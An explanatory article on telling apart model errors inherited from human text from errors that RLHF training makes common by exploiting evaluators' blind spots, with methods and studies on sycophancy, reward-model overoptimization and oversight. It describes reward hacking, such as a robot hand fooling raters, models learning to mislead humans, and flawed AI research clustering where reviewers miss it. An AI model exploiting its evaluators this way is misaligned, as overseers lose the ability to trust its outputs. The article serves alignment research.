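# How to tell whether a model's error was inherited from humans or exploits their judgment

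## What it means for an error to be inherited or to exploit human judgment

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from examples. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of human writing, and most then train it further on human ratings of its answers. Both stages can teach it falsehoods. In the first, the model copies a mistake that people make, which is an inherited error. In the second, raters accept a wrong answer, so training rewards it and the model learns to give more answers like it. This is an exploiting error, which becomes frequent because of a weakness in the raters' judgment. Telling the two apart is a difficult practical problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

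*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI text predictor, on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, and GPT-3 claimed that coughing can help stop a heart attack. GPT-3 had learned from web pages and other text, so we might suspect that it picked up a popular misconception. Now suppose that an assistant trained on human ratings gives the same answer. It may also be repeating the web. But hurried raters with no medical training may have preferred a brisk, practical instruction to a vaguer true answer, and training may then have made such instructions more common. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants judged medical answers from doctors on an online health platform and from a language model, whose answers physicians had sorted by accuracy. The model's low-accuracy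 answers scored, on average, about as well as the doctors' answers. Raters could therefore have rewarded a false medical answer, but the study doesn't show that this explains any particular error, and rereading the answer won't settle the matter.

### Where human error gets in

Human errors can first enter a model through web text. A base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, gives high probability to whatever its training text makes likely, true or not. Lin and colleagues call the resulting mistakes imitative falsehoods. Errors can also enter through demonstrations, which are good answers that developers pay people to write for the model to imitate. A writer who believes the coughing story will write it down. The model trained on these demonstrations, before anyone optimizes it against an evaluator, is the starting policy (a "policy" is a model viewed as a chooser of outputs).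 Some developers skip the demonstrations and use the base model as the starting policy.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge answers instead of writing them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. Typically an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Annotators get tired and hold misconceptions, and many are paid per item, which gives them a reason to cut corners. They can also make the same mistakes as one another, which then don't cancel out. Giving them more time only partly helps. In a summarization study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors.

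Human verdicts are too expensive to collect for every answer that training generates, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts them. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by 2 points. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

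New errors can arise here even when every label is right, because many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons. Confidence is the example that Casper and colleagues give. If a base model's confident answers also tend to be its correct ones, the reward model learns that sounding confident is good, and it goes on paying for confidence that the facts don't support. So the coughing claim could score well without any annotator ever having seen it. (Some newer methods, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists, skip the explicit reward model and tune the policy on preference data directly. Mistakes in the data then have one fewer step to travel.)

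Last, the developer trains the policy against the scores. Training usually maximizes average reward minus a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods select for whatever the evaluator scores highly, including mistakes. Optimization pressure is the strength of that selection, which grows with the number of samples, the length of training or the weight on reward.

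### Four explanations from two questions

An investigator who finds the coughing claim in a finished model can ask whether the error would occur as often if nobody had used this evaluator to select outputs. They can also ask whether a careful person, doing the same task in good faith with the same materials, would make the same error.

If both answers are yes, the error is inherited: people make it, and the model reproduces it without any selection for fooling anyone. If both are no, it is an exploiting error. Casper and colleagues describe a very clear example, in which human raters watched two-dimensional renderings of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. Instead of reaching for the object, the hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight, where they couldn't tell this apart from grasping, and people trying to pick something up don't make that mistake.

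An error is an amplified bias when people and the starting policy already made it, and optimization made it more common because the evaluator favours it.

The remaining combination is an error that needs no selection and that careful people don't make. It usually points to incapacity, meaning the model lacked the information or skill to be right. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-3, asked for 1241 × 123, output 14812, when the product is 152,643. GPT-3 hadn't learned to multiply, and there is no popular misconception about this product that it could have copied.

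In the second question, "careful" means paying ordinary attention, not having expertise; a sensible layperson might well believe the coughing story. Careless human errors, such as those in sloppy code, also get into training text, and a model that copies them has still inherited them. For those errors, it is better to check the data, or what people actually produce, than to imagine an ideal worker. A further test for incapacity is whether the model would still have been wrong if its evaluator had accepted only correct answers. This test is decisive when a person missing the same information would also fail.

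Errors can't be sorted cleanly into those inherited from humans and those that exploit human judgment, because human ratings can amplify a bias the model has inherited. Raters share the misconceptions of the people who write web pages, so they are likely to let through errors that are common in text. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe this for models that agree with a user's mistaken belief, where a rater who shares the belief will tend to prefer the answer that endorses it.

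In Shapira and colleagues' idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. So the odds of an error after training equal its odds before training multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the average of e^(β*r*) among the starting policy's wrong answers divided by the same average among its right ones. Suppose the ratio is 12. A misconception that the starting policy gave 4% of the time rises to 33%. A fabrication that it gave once in 10,000 answers rises to about once in 800, and one that it never gave stays at zero. The evaluator's preferences therefore matter most where the starting policy is already uncertain, and Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the policy starts out confident. They conclude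 that optimization amplifies such a bias without creating it, and they trace the bias to the learned reward and, through it, to the raters' preferences.

In the earlier example, the model now errs 33% of the time. About an eighth of those errors would have occurred anyway, but an investigator can't tell from a single answer whether it is one of them. The cause explains the error rate, so the investigator has to measure rates to find it. The difference between amplified bias and exploitation is also one of degree. On this account, even a pure exploit began as a rare accident in the starting policy that strong enough pressure made common.

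### Fooling the reward model and fooling people

RLHF has at least two evaluators that an error can exploit: the reward model and the people whose verdicts it predicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by defining three rewards. The first is true correctness, taken from careful sources such as untimed experts. The second is the rating that a person with limited time gives. The third is the automatic score that training uses to approximate the second.

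The proxy evaluator is whichever evaluator the model trains against, such as a reward model, a hurried rater or an AI judge. The gold evaluator is a more trustworthy one that researchers use to check outputs but not to train the model. "Gold" is a relative term, since even a panel of experts can be wrong.

When a model exploits only the reward model, people who see the output recognize that it is bad. Wen and colleagues mention a summarizer that was trained on an automatic word-overlap score and produced barely readable summaries. Without a KL penalty, language models in RLHF have drifted into nonsense that still scored well. Wen and colleagues consider this kind of failure less harmful than exploiting human judgment, because people can reject output they see is bad. It also arises more easily in training, because automatic scores are often simple and the model gets direct feedback from them,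 whereas a trick that works on people has to carry over from the training score to someone the model never trained against.

An error that exploits a proxy for human judgment can also exploit the people it imitates, because the proxy reproduces their weaknesses. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues observed that their raters checked each program with a couple of simple tests, so they built a proxy that accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The proxy's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. A model that learns to satisfy such a proxy has therefore learned most of what it needs to satisfy the raters.

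They reported that people accepted wrong answers considerably more often after RLHF. The result is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading-comprehension task and found that the model was given only the opening of each story, which in nearly nine cases out of ten was too little to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the story. If they are right, those answers were wrong because the model lacked the text it needed, though selection may still explain why they were persuasive. What makes an answer wrong can differ from what makes it persuasive, so it is worth asking about both.

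The distinction between the two targets also determines whether more of the same feedback will help. When a policy starts producing outputs that its reward model misjudges, the standard response is to collect new human labels on those outputs. These labels correct the reward model if people spot the error, but confirm the error if people accept it. Checking the finished model with ordinary human ratings has the same weakness because, as Casper and colleagues point out, human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so both fail on the same errors.

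### Why the cause matters

Knowing that an error was inherited helps the person who has to fix the model, though it doesn't help a patient who takes the model's bad advice about a heart attack. The obvious remedy for an inherited error is better data, either cleaner text or demonstrations from people who know the subject. Scaling up the model is unlikely to help, because a larger model learns its training text more faithfully, including the misconceptions. If the error came from incapacity, the remedy is to supply the missing information or skill, or to train the model to say it doesn't know.

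With amplified bias, weaker optimization brings the error rate back towards its starting level, but no lower, and loses some of the training's intended benefit. Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop the rate of such answers from rising. This correction needs a reliable way to detect those answers, and they warn that optimizing against a noisy detector could lead the model to exploit the detector in turn.

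When people themselves accept the error, the evaluator has to improve, which may require more time, more information, or help from another AI system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two ways to provide AI help under the heading of scalable oversight: giving human judges an AI assistant, and having them judge a debate between strong models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can still produce systematic errors under such protocols.

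The cause of an error also matters in judging whether an alignment method is sound. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train a model to report what it knows, and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which the method would fail. The running example is an AI system that guards a diamond and could tamper with the camera that its owners watch. To win, the breaker must show that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew better. If a thief's trick fools the AI system too, even an honest model would report that the diamond is safe, so the error matters to the owner but does not count against the training method. The method fails if it produces a model that could report the truth but instead reports what a human observer would believe.

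*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also compares AI with people, in this case to assess plans to hand safety research over to AI agents. Human researchers make undetected errors too, so it isn't enough to show that AI research contains some. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI errors would be harder to catch because AI work is optimized more heavily for human approval than human work is, so the remaining errors will cluster among those reviewers are least likely to notice. Such errors exploit human judgment. They also worry that, even without this selection, agents may make "alien" mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test to the model under examination. Both arguments are based on how these systems work, and neither shows how large the effect is. If most errors in AI-written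 research turned out to be ones human researchers already make, the first argument would be much weaker, but the second would still hold.

The same human weakness can even change category depending on the questions people face. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, examines the assumption that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. But ε depends on where the questions come from. If people err on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, debaters trained to win may steer every dispute into that 1%, and the judge could then be wrong nearly every time. A human error rate measured on everyday questions is therefore a poor guide to how the same people will do against a system that has learned which questions to ask them.

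### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different findings, so they can be tested. The table lists what each predicts in a clear case. One of the tests uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations. No single row separates all four explanations, and real cases will be less clear. In particular, a model can make an exploiting error without knowing the right answer. If it has no way to be right, it may learn to bluff, and its error will then match incapacity in the rows on ability and probing, and exploitation in the other rows.

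| Test | Inherited error | Exploiting error | Amplified bias | Incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before feedback training | About as high as in the finished model | Near zero | Noticeable, but lower than in the finished model | High already |
| Error rate as optimization pressure rises | Roughly flat | Climbs from almost nothing | Climbs from its starting level | Roughly flat, though wrong answers may become more polished |
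| Regrading by a gold evaluator | Finds errors the proxy missed, in similar numbers before and after training | Finds more and more errors that the proxy accepts | Same widening gap, mostly on mistakes people already make | Finds low accuracy throughout |
| Giving the model full information and a fair chance to be right | Often right when the task clearly asks for the truth | Right, unless it was bluffing | Often right | Wrong until the missing information or skill arrives |
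| Probing for the correct answer | May find it, or may find only the misconception | Finds it while the output is wrong, unless the model was bluffing | Often finds it | Finds nothing better than a guess |
| Training against a different evaluator | Rate stays put unless the new evaluator penalizes the error | Error disappears, or gives way to one that suits the new evaluator's blind spots | Rate falls back towards its starting level, or below it if the new evaluator penalizes the error | Still unable to answer correctly; a strict evaluator may teach it to decline |

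## Checking whether the error was there before training on feedback

The most direct way to find out whether training on feedback caused an error is to look for the error in the model before that training. An investigator collects questions on which the error can occur and gives them to people, the base model, the instruction-tuned model (the one trained on demonstrations) and the finished model. An inherited error should be about as common in the base model as in the finished one, and people should make it on the same questions. If the error first appears after training on feedback, the evaluator is the most likely source.

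### Making the comparison fair

Only the training should differ between the models being compared. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of five open model families exactly the same input. Every multiple-choice question came in a plain form and in a form with a misleading cue, such as a remark that the answer is C. They counted a mistake only when a model answered the plain form correctly and then switched to the cued answer, which excluded questions the model couldn't have answered anyway. The tuned Llama model switched on about 5,950 pairs of questions, and its base model on 11. In four of the five families, the base model's count was less than 4% of the tuned model's.

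Comparing only two versions of a model doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. The developers of the Olmo models also publish the intermediate versions, and Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, applied the same measure to all of them. They studied arbitrary preferences, not factual errors. For example, when asked to choose a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B answered "Monarch" 30 times out of 30. The researchers counted a model as biased on a prompt if it gave the same answer in more than 65% of samples. The base model was biased on 17.8% of 4,442 prompts. This rose to 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after direct preference optimization (DPO, one of the methods that skip the reward model) and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

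Almost all of that growth was in preferences tied to a particular phrasing. Vo and colleagues also put each question in 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Preferences that survived the rewording were nearly as common in the base model (9.8% of prompts) as in the final one (12.6%). The instruction-tuned model's most robust preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, and its most fragile ones 21%. An investigator who asks each question in only one wording could easily blame later training for a bias that was already in the base model.

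It also helps to compare the model with one that went through the same stages on different data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a bias towards harmless options through two Olmo pipelines. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, the bias stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning, then jumped at DPO. The corresponding reasoning model also went through DPO, but its bias stayed near the base level throughout. The chat model's preference data ranked assistant responses, while the reasoning model's data contrasted a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's. The jump therefore probably came from what the preference data rewarded, not from preference training itself. An error that exploits human judgment should show a similar pattern, but so would any other behaviour learned from the preference data.

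### Falsehoods that models learn by imitation

TruthfulQA, the 2021 benchmark that produced the coughing example, was an early test for inherited errors in models that had not been trained on feedback. The best model Lin and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The smaller models did better partly because they said little, and the benchmark counts an uninformative answer as truthful.

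Lin and colleagues read the trend as a sign of imitation, but it could also have come from how they chose the questions. They had discarded drafts that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the benchmark might have collected odd wordings that trip up large models. To check, they changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia. On these controls, truthfulness rose with model size in every family. Rephrasing the original questions barely changed the scores, and GPT-Neo/J also became less truthful with size, although nobody had filtered the questions against it. These results make a problem with syntax unlikely, but Lin and colleagues acknowledged that weaknesses in handling meaning were harder to rule out.

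*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classed the TruthfulQA result as unwanted imitation of training data. That trend hasn't lasted. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to improve with size even among base models. The creators were less sure about the version in which models write their own answers. There is therefore less reason to expect larger models to repeat more misconceptions, and size is no longer a useful test for imitation. The post also reports that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability, so on these questions later training has on the whole removed human falsehoods.

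Repeating the comparison today requires allowing for flaws in TruthfulQA. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined the benchmark's current format, which offers one true and one false answer. Without seeing the question, a simple classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, using six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. True answers in TruthfulQA often deny something, so tuning that shifts a model toward cautious denials could raise its score without making it better informed. Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the same classifier does little better than chance, but models may have seen these questions in training because the benchmark is public.

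### Swapping the instruction data

Earlier comparisons of cognitive biases before and after tuning gave conflicting results. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which intuitive biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction tuning introduced biases that the base model lacked. Following a single model through training can't show where such biases come from, because each base model is tuned on its own data.

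Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the instruction datasets of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is normally finetuned on Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which collects more than a thousand language tasks. They trained each model on each dataset and ran all four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the initial values of the new parameters.

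They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. To test for anchoring, they asked each model what percentage it would allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Scores should be similar among models that share an instruction dataset if that data determines the biases, and among models that share a pretrained base if pretraining does.

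They compared the groupings using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
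| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By an algorithm given no labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by base model did at least as well as an algorithm that chose its own groups. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned on shared datasets. Still, 0.104 is low in absolute terms, so the groups overlap a great deal. The finer-grained scores also show a small but statistically significant effect of the instruction data. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture too, so "pretraining" here means everything that distinguishes the two base models, and the experiment doesn't trace any bias to human text in particular.

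The result shows that a before-and-after comparison can wrongly suggest that tuning created a bias. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their usual tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which barely shows in the base model's answers until tuning brings it out.

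Some biases also varied by seed, from near zero with one to strong with another. Averages over three seeds correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A single training run is therefore weak evidence that a particular bias has appeared or disappeared.

Itzhak and colleagues tested instruction tuning, not RLHF. Their models learned from fixed examples, with no evaluator choosing among the models' own outputs, so the experiment can't show whether such selection introduces errors. The equivalent test for RLHF would train each of two base models with each of two reward models. Even that would need care, because developers usually build a reward model from a base model, and the reward model inherits biases from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama, which favoured words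 related to agency, with reward models built on Gemma, which favoured words related to communion. When they were trained on the same preferences, the gap narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. An error that first appears after RLHF could therefore have come from the reward model's pretraining.

### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

Models can also inherit errors from labels, and researchers can observe this directly by choosing a supervisor whose mistakes they know. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model did not copy every mistake. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half the accuracy gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4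 trained on correct labels. The larger models closed much less of the gap when trained as reward models.

The students did copy some mistakes. On a two-way choice, a student that is always right agrees with a 70%-accurate supervisor 70% of the time. Agreement can rise above 70% only if more than half of the student's own mistakes fall on questions that the supervisor also got wrong. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy also tended to rise and then fall within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Adding a training term that let the student keep its own confident answers reduced the copying.

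Some of this overlap may come from questions that are hard for both models. The large model trained on correct labels can serve as a control. If the student shares more errors with the supervisor than this control does, the student probably copied the extra ones.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorize them. Later work helps to explain this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found across 12 pairs of models that students gained more from training when they differed more from their supervisors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved for linear learners that a student takes on the parts of a supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a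 student error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisor's error.

The number of mistakes in a set of human labels is therefore a poor guide to how many the model will inherit. A model learns little from random slips but easily picks up a misconception that annotators apply consistently. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may also imitate people more readily than the student models in their experiments imitated small models, because pretraining on human text teaches a model a lot about how people think. The encouraging trend with size may not hold for human supervisors.

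### Matching errors question by question

Two error rates can be equal even though the errors fall on different questions. If a model learned its mistakes from people, it should tend to go wrong where they do. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters. For each question, the investigator records whether people and the model were both right, both wrong or split. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which they were both right or both wrong. Kappa then corrects for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

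κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose people are right on 70% of questions and the model on 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so expected agreement is 0.62. If observed agreement is 0.80, kappa is 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. Out of 100 questions, people and the model both miss 15, where chance would give 6, and the model misses only 5 that people get right. (Kappa can't reach 1 here, because people make more mistakes than the model. The most it could be is about 0.74.)

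People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so it makes sense to compare the model's kappa with the kappa between people. In the visual task of *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the latter averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs of people.

A high kappa doesn't show that the model learned its errors from people. The same paper shows that kappa's numerator is twice the covariance between the model's correctness on each item and the share of people who got it right. Kappa is therefore positive whenever the model does better on questions that people find easier, for whatever reason. People and the model can both get a long calculation wrong or misread an ambiguous sentence without either having learned from the other.

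Goel and colleagues point out that kappa also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which makes models look too similar. Their alternative, CAPA, compares the probabilities that two models give to each option, so different wrong choices count as disagreement. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that models and people who failed the same memory trials often failed them differently, which a comparison based only on right and wrong would miss. When models given one memory-related prompt recalled a string of digits wrongly, 87% of their answers still had the right length, compared with 55% for people.

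Sharing specific wrong answers is stronger evidence, especially if small changes to a question affect people and models alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes such parallels in everyday reasoning, including pairs of prompts that differ by one word. It also considers that the match could be misleading because participants may have been inattentive or some may have used language models to answer. A human baseline from an online survey needs checking for both problems.

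Comparing many models can show whether an error is peculiar to one training run, but shared errors have several possible causes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) likewise found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

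When several models make the same error, the cause could be popular misconceptions in web text, a tempting option, a mistake in the answer key, or reward models that favour the same things. Agreement across models makes an accident of one training run unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the error was inherited from humans or exploits their judgment.

If an AI system does the grading, errors it shares with the model can distort the before-and-after comparison. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as right. Using human-checked answers at every stage avoids this problem.

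### When the base model only looks clean

A base model may show no error only because it doesn't understand the task. For example, it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering. In a test like the belief-bias one, a base model that answers at random in both conditions scores zero, as an unbiased model would. Gupta and colleagues' count has a related weakness, since a base model that gets fewer of the plain questions right has fewer chances to switch. Investigators can reduce the problem with a question-and-answer template, as Vo and colleagues did, or with a few worked examples in the prompt. They should also include control questions in the same format. If the base model fails those too, its low error rate on the main questions is little evidence that the error was absent before training on feedback.

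The latent biases that Itzhak and colleagues describe are harder to rule out. Gupta and colleagues looked for traces of them in the base models' internal activations. They took the questions on which the tuned model had switched or held firm, fed them to the base model, and tested whether its activations distinguished the two groups. To correct for differences in difficulty, they subtracted the result for the same questions without the cue. In the four base models that rarely switched, the cue added between 0.01 and 0.09 to the AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one), and the effect was statistically significant in three of them. In the tuned models, the corresponding signal exceeded chance by 0.20 to 0.31. So most of these base models had a weak signal that tuning could build on.

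In the fifth family, Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model switched on 5,580 pairs, more than the tuned version's 3,680. Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason, but their comparison couldn't test it. If they are right, the base model had already absorbed habits that an earlier model acquired after its own pretraining. The same can happen unintentionally when developers collect recent web pages, many of which contain model output, and the problem has grown as more text comes from AI systems. An error in a recent base model may therefore have begun as an exploiting error in an older model. A base model whose training text predates widely used chatbots is a safer baseline.

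Finally, an error can be too rare to turn up in a sample. If a base model gives a certain false answer once in 1,000 attempts, an investigator who draws 30 answers has a 97% chance of never seeing it. If *n* samples contain no errors, the investigator can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Optimization can make a rare error common, so it matters whether the error is rare or absent. An investigator with access to the model's probabilities can instead compute how likely the model is to give the false answer, much as Lin and colleagues did for their multiple-choice questions.

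An error may have appeared in a base model's training data even if the model gives it almost no probability. Where the data are public, an investigator can search them, but may find little. Vo and colleagues searched about 1.9 million instruction-tuning examples for short responses to similar requests that contained the answer the model favoured, and could trace only a small fraction of the biases to a particular example. That kind of search won't find a tendency that thousands of documents each support a little.

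## Measuring whether the error grows with optimization pressure

Raising the optimization pressure in steps and recording the error rate at each step is more informative than comparing a model only before and after training. The rate of an inherited error should stay roughly level, while the rate of an error that the evaluator favours should rise.

### Running the experiment

The investigator picks a fixed set of prompts on which the error can occur and freezes the evaluator, so that the questions and scoring stay the same throughout. They also need a way to detect the error that doesn't rely on that evaluator, such as a list of correct answers.

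The easiest way to vary optimization pressure is best-of-*n* sampling. The investigator draws, say, 256 answers to each prompt from the starting policy, scores them all, and works out how often the top-scoring answer in a group of 2, 4, 8 and so on would contain the error. The investigator can use the same batch of answers for every value of *n*. The model's weights don't change, so any rise in the error rate comes from selection alone.

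Training takes more compute but is closer to what developers do. The investigator can train several copies of the model for the same number of steps with different reward strengths (the β in the idealized version of RLHF described earlier), or save checkpoints during a single run. Checkpoints are convenient because developers usually keep them anyway, but later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in more than optimization pressure.

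At each level of optimization pressure, the investigator subtracts the starting policy's error rate from the model's and plots the difference. Otherwise, an error in 30% of the finished model's answers looks like a product of training, even if the starting policy already made it 28% of the time.

### Putting pressure on a scale

The horizontal axis of the plot is usually KL divergence. For each answer sampled from the optimized policy, one divides its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and takes the logarithm. KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

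For best-of-*n* there is a formula:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

To see why, let *U* be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer can come up in any of *n* draws and must then beat the other *n* − 1, so selection multiplies its probability by *nU*^(*n*−1). The logarithm of this factor is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *U*. Among winning answers log *U* averages −1/*n*, which gives the formula, assuming no two answers tie. Best-of-4 therefore moves the output distribution by about 0.64 nats, and best-of-1,000 by about 5.9.

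Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the early measurements on this scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They found overoptimization, meaning that the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept improving.

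With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the gold score *R*:

- for best-of-*n*, *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- for reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and on the method. The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at *n* = 60,000.

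Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the gold score fell more slowly. It also fell less with proxies trained on more comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

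A gold score that falls as selection gets stronger suggests that the proxy makes systematic mistakes on the unusual answers that strong selection reaches. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved random noise, some answers would be selected for lucky noise rather than quality, but the gold score would still keep rising. Their example of a systematic mistake is answer length, which a proxy may keep rewarding after extra length has stopped helping, much like confidence in the earlier example.

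These curves show how optimization exploits a reward model, not how it exploits people. The gold score came from another reward model, so the experiment did not cover the mistakes human labellers would make, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If raters had approved of the coughing story from the start, a gold model trained on their ratings would also have scored it highly, and the gold score would not have fallen as the story spread.

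Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts under seven settings of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries were better than those in the dataset. Again, quality rose and then fell. When the constraint was loose, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted these results well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score.

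The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. Weaker models also relied more on length, a simple feature that human preference data tends to favour. Correcting the objective for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so the models can't have been exploiting length alone.

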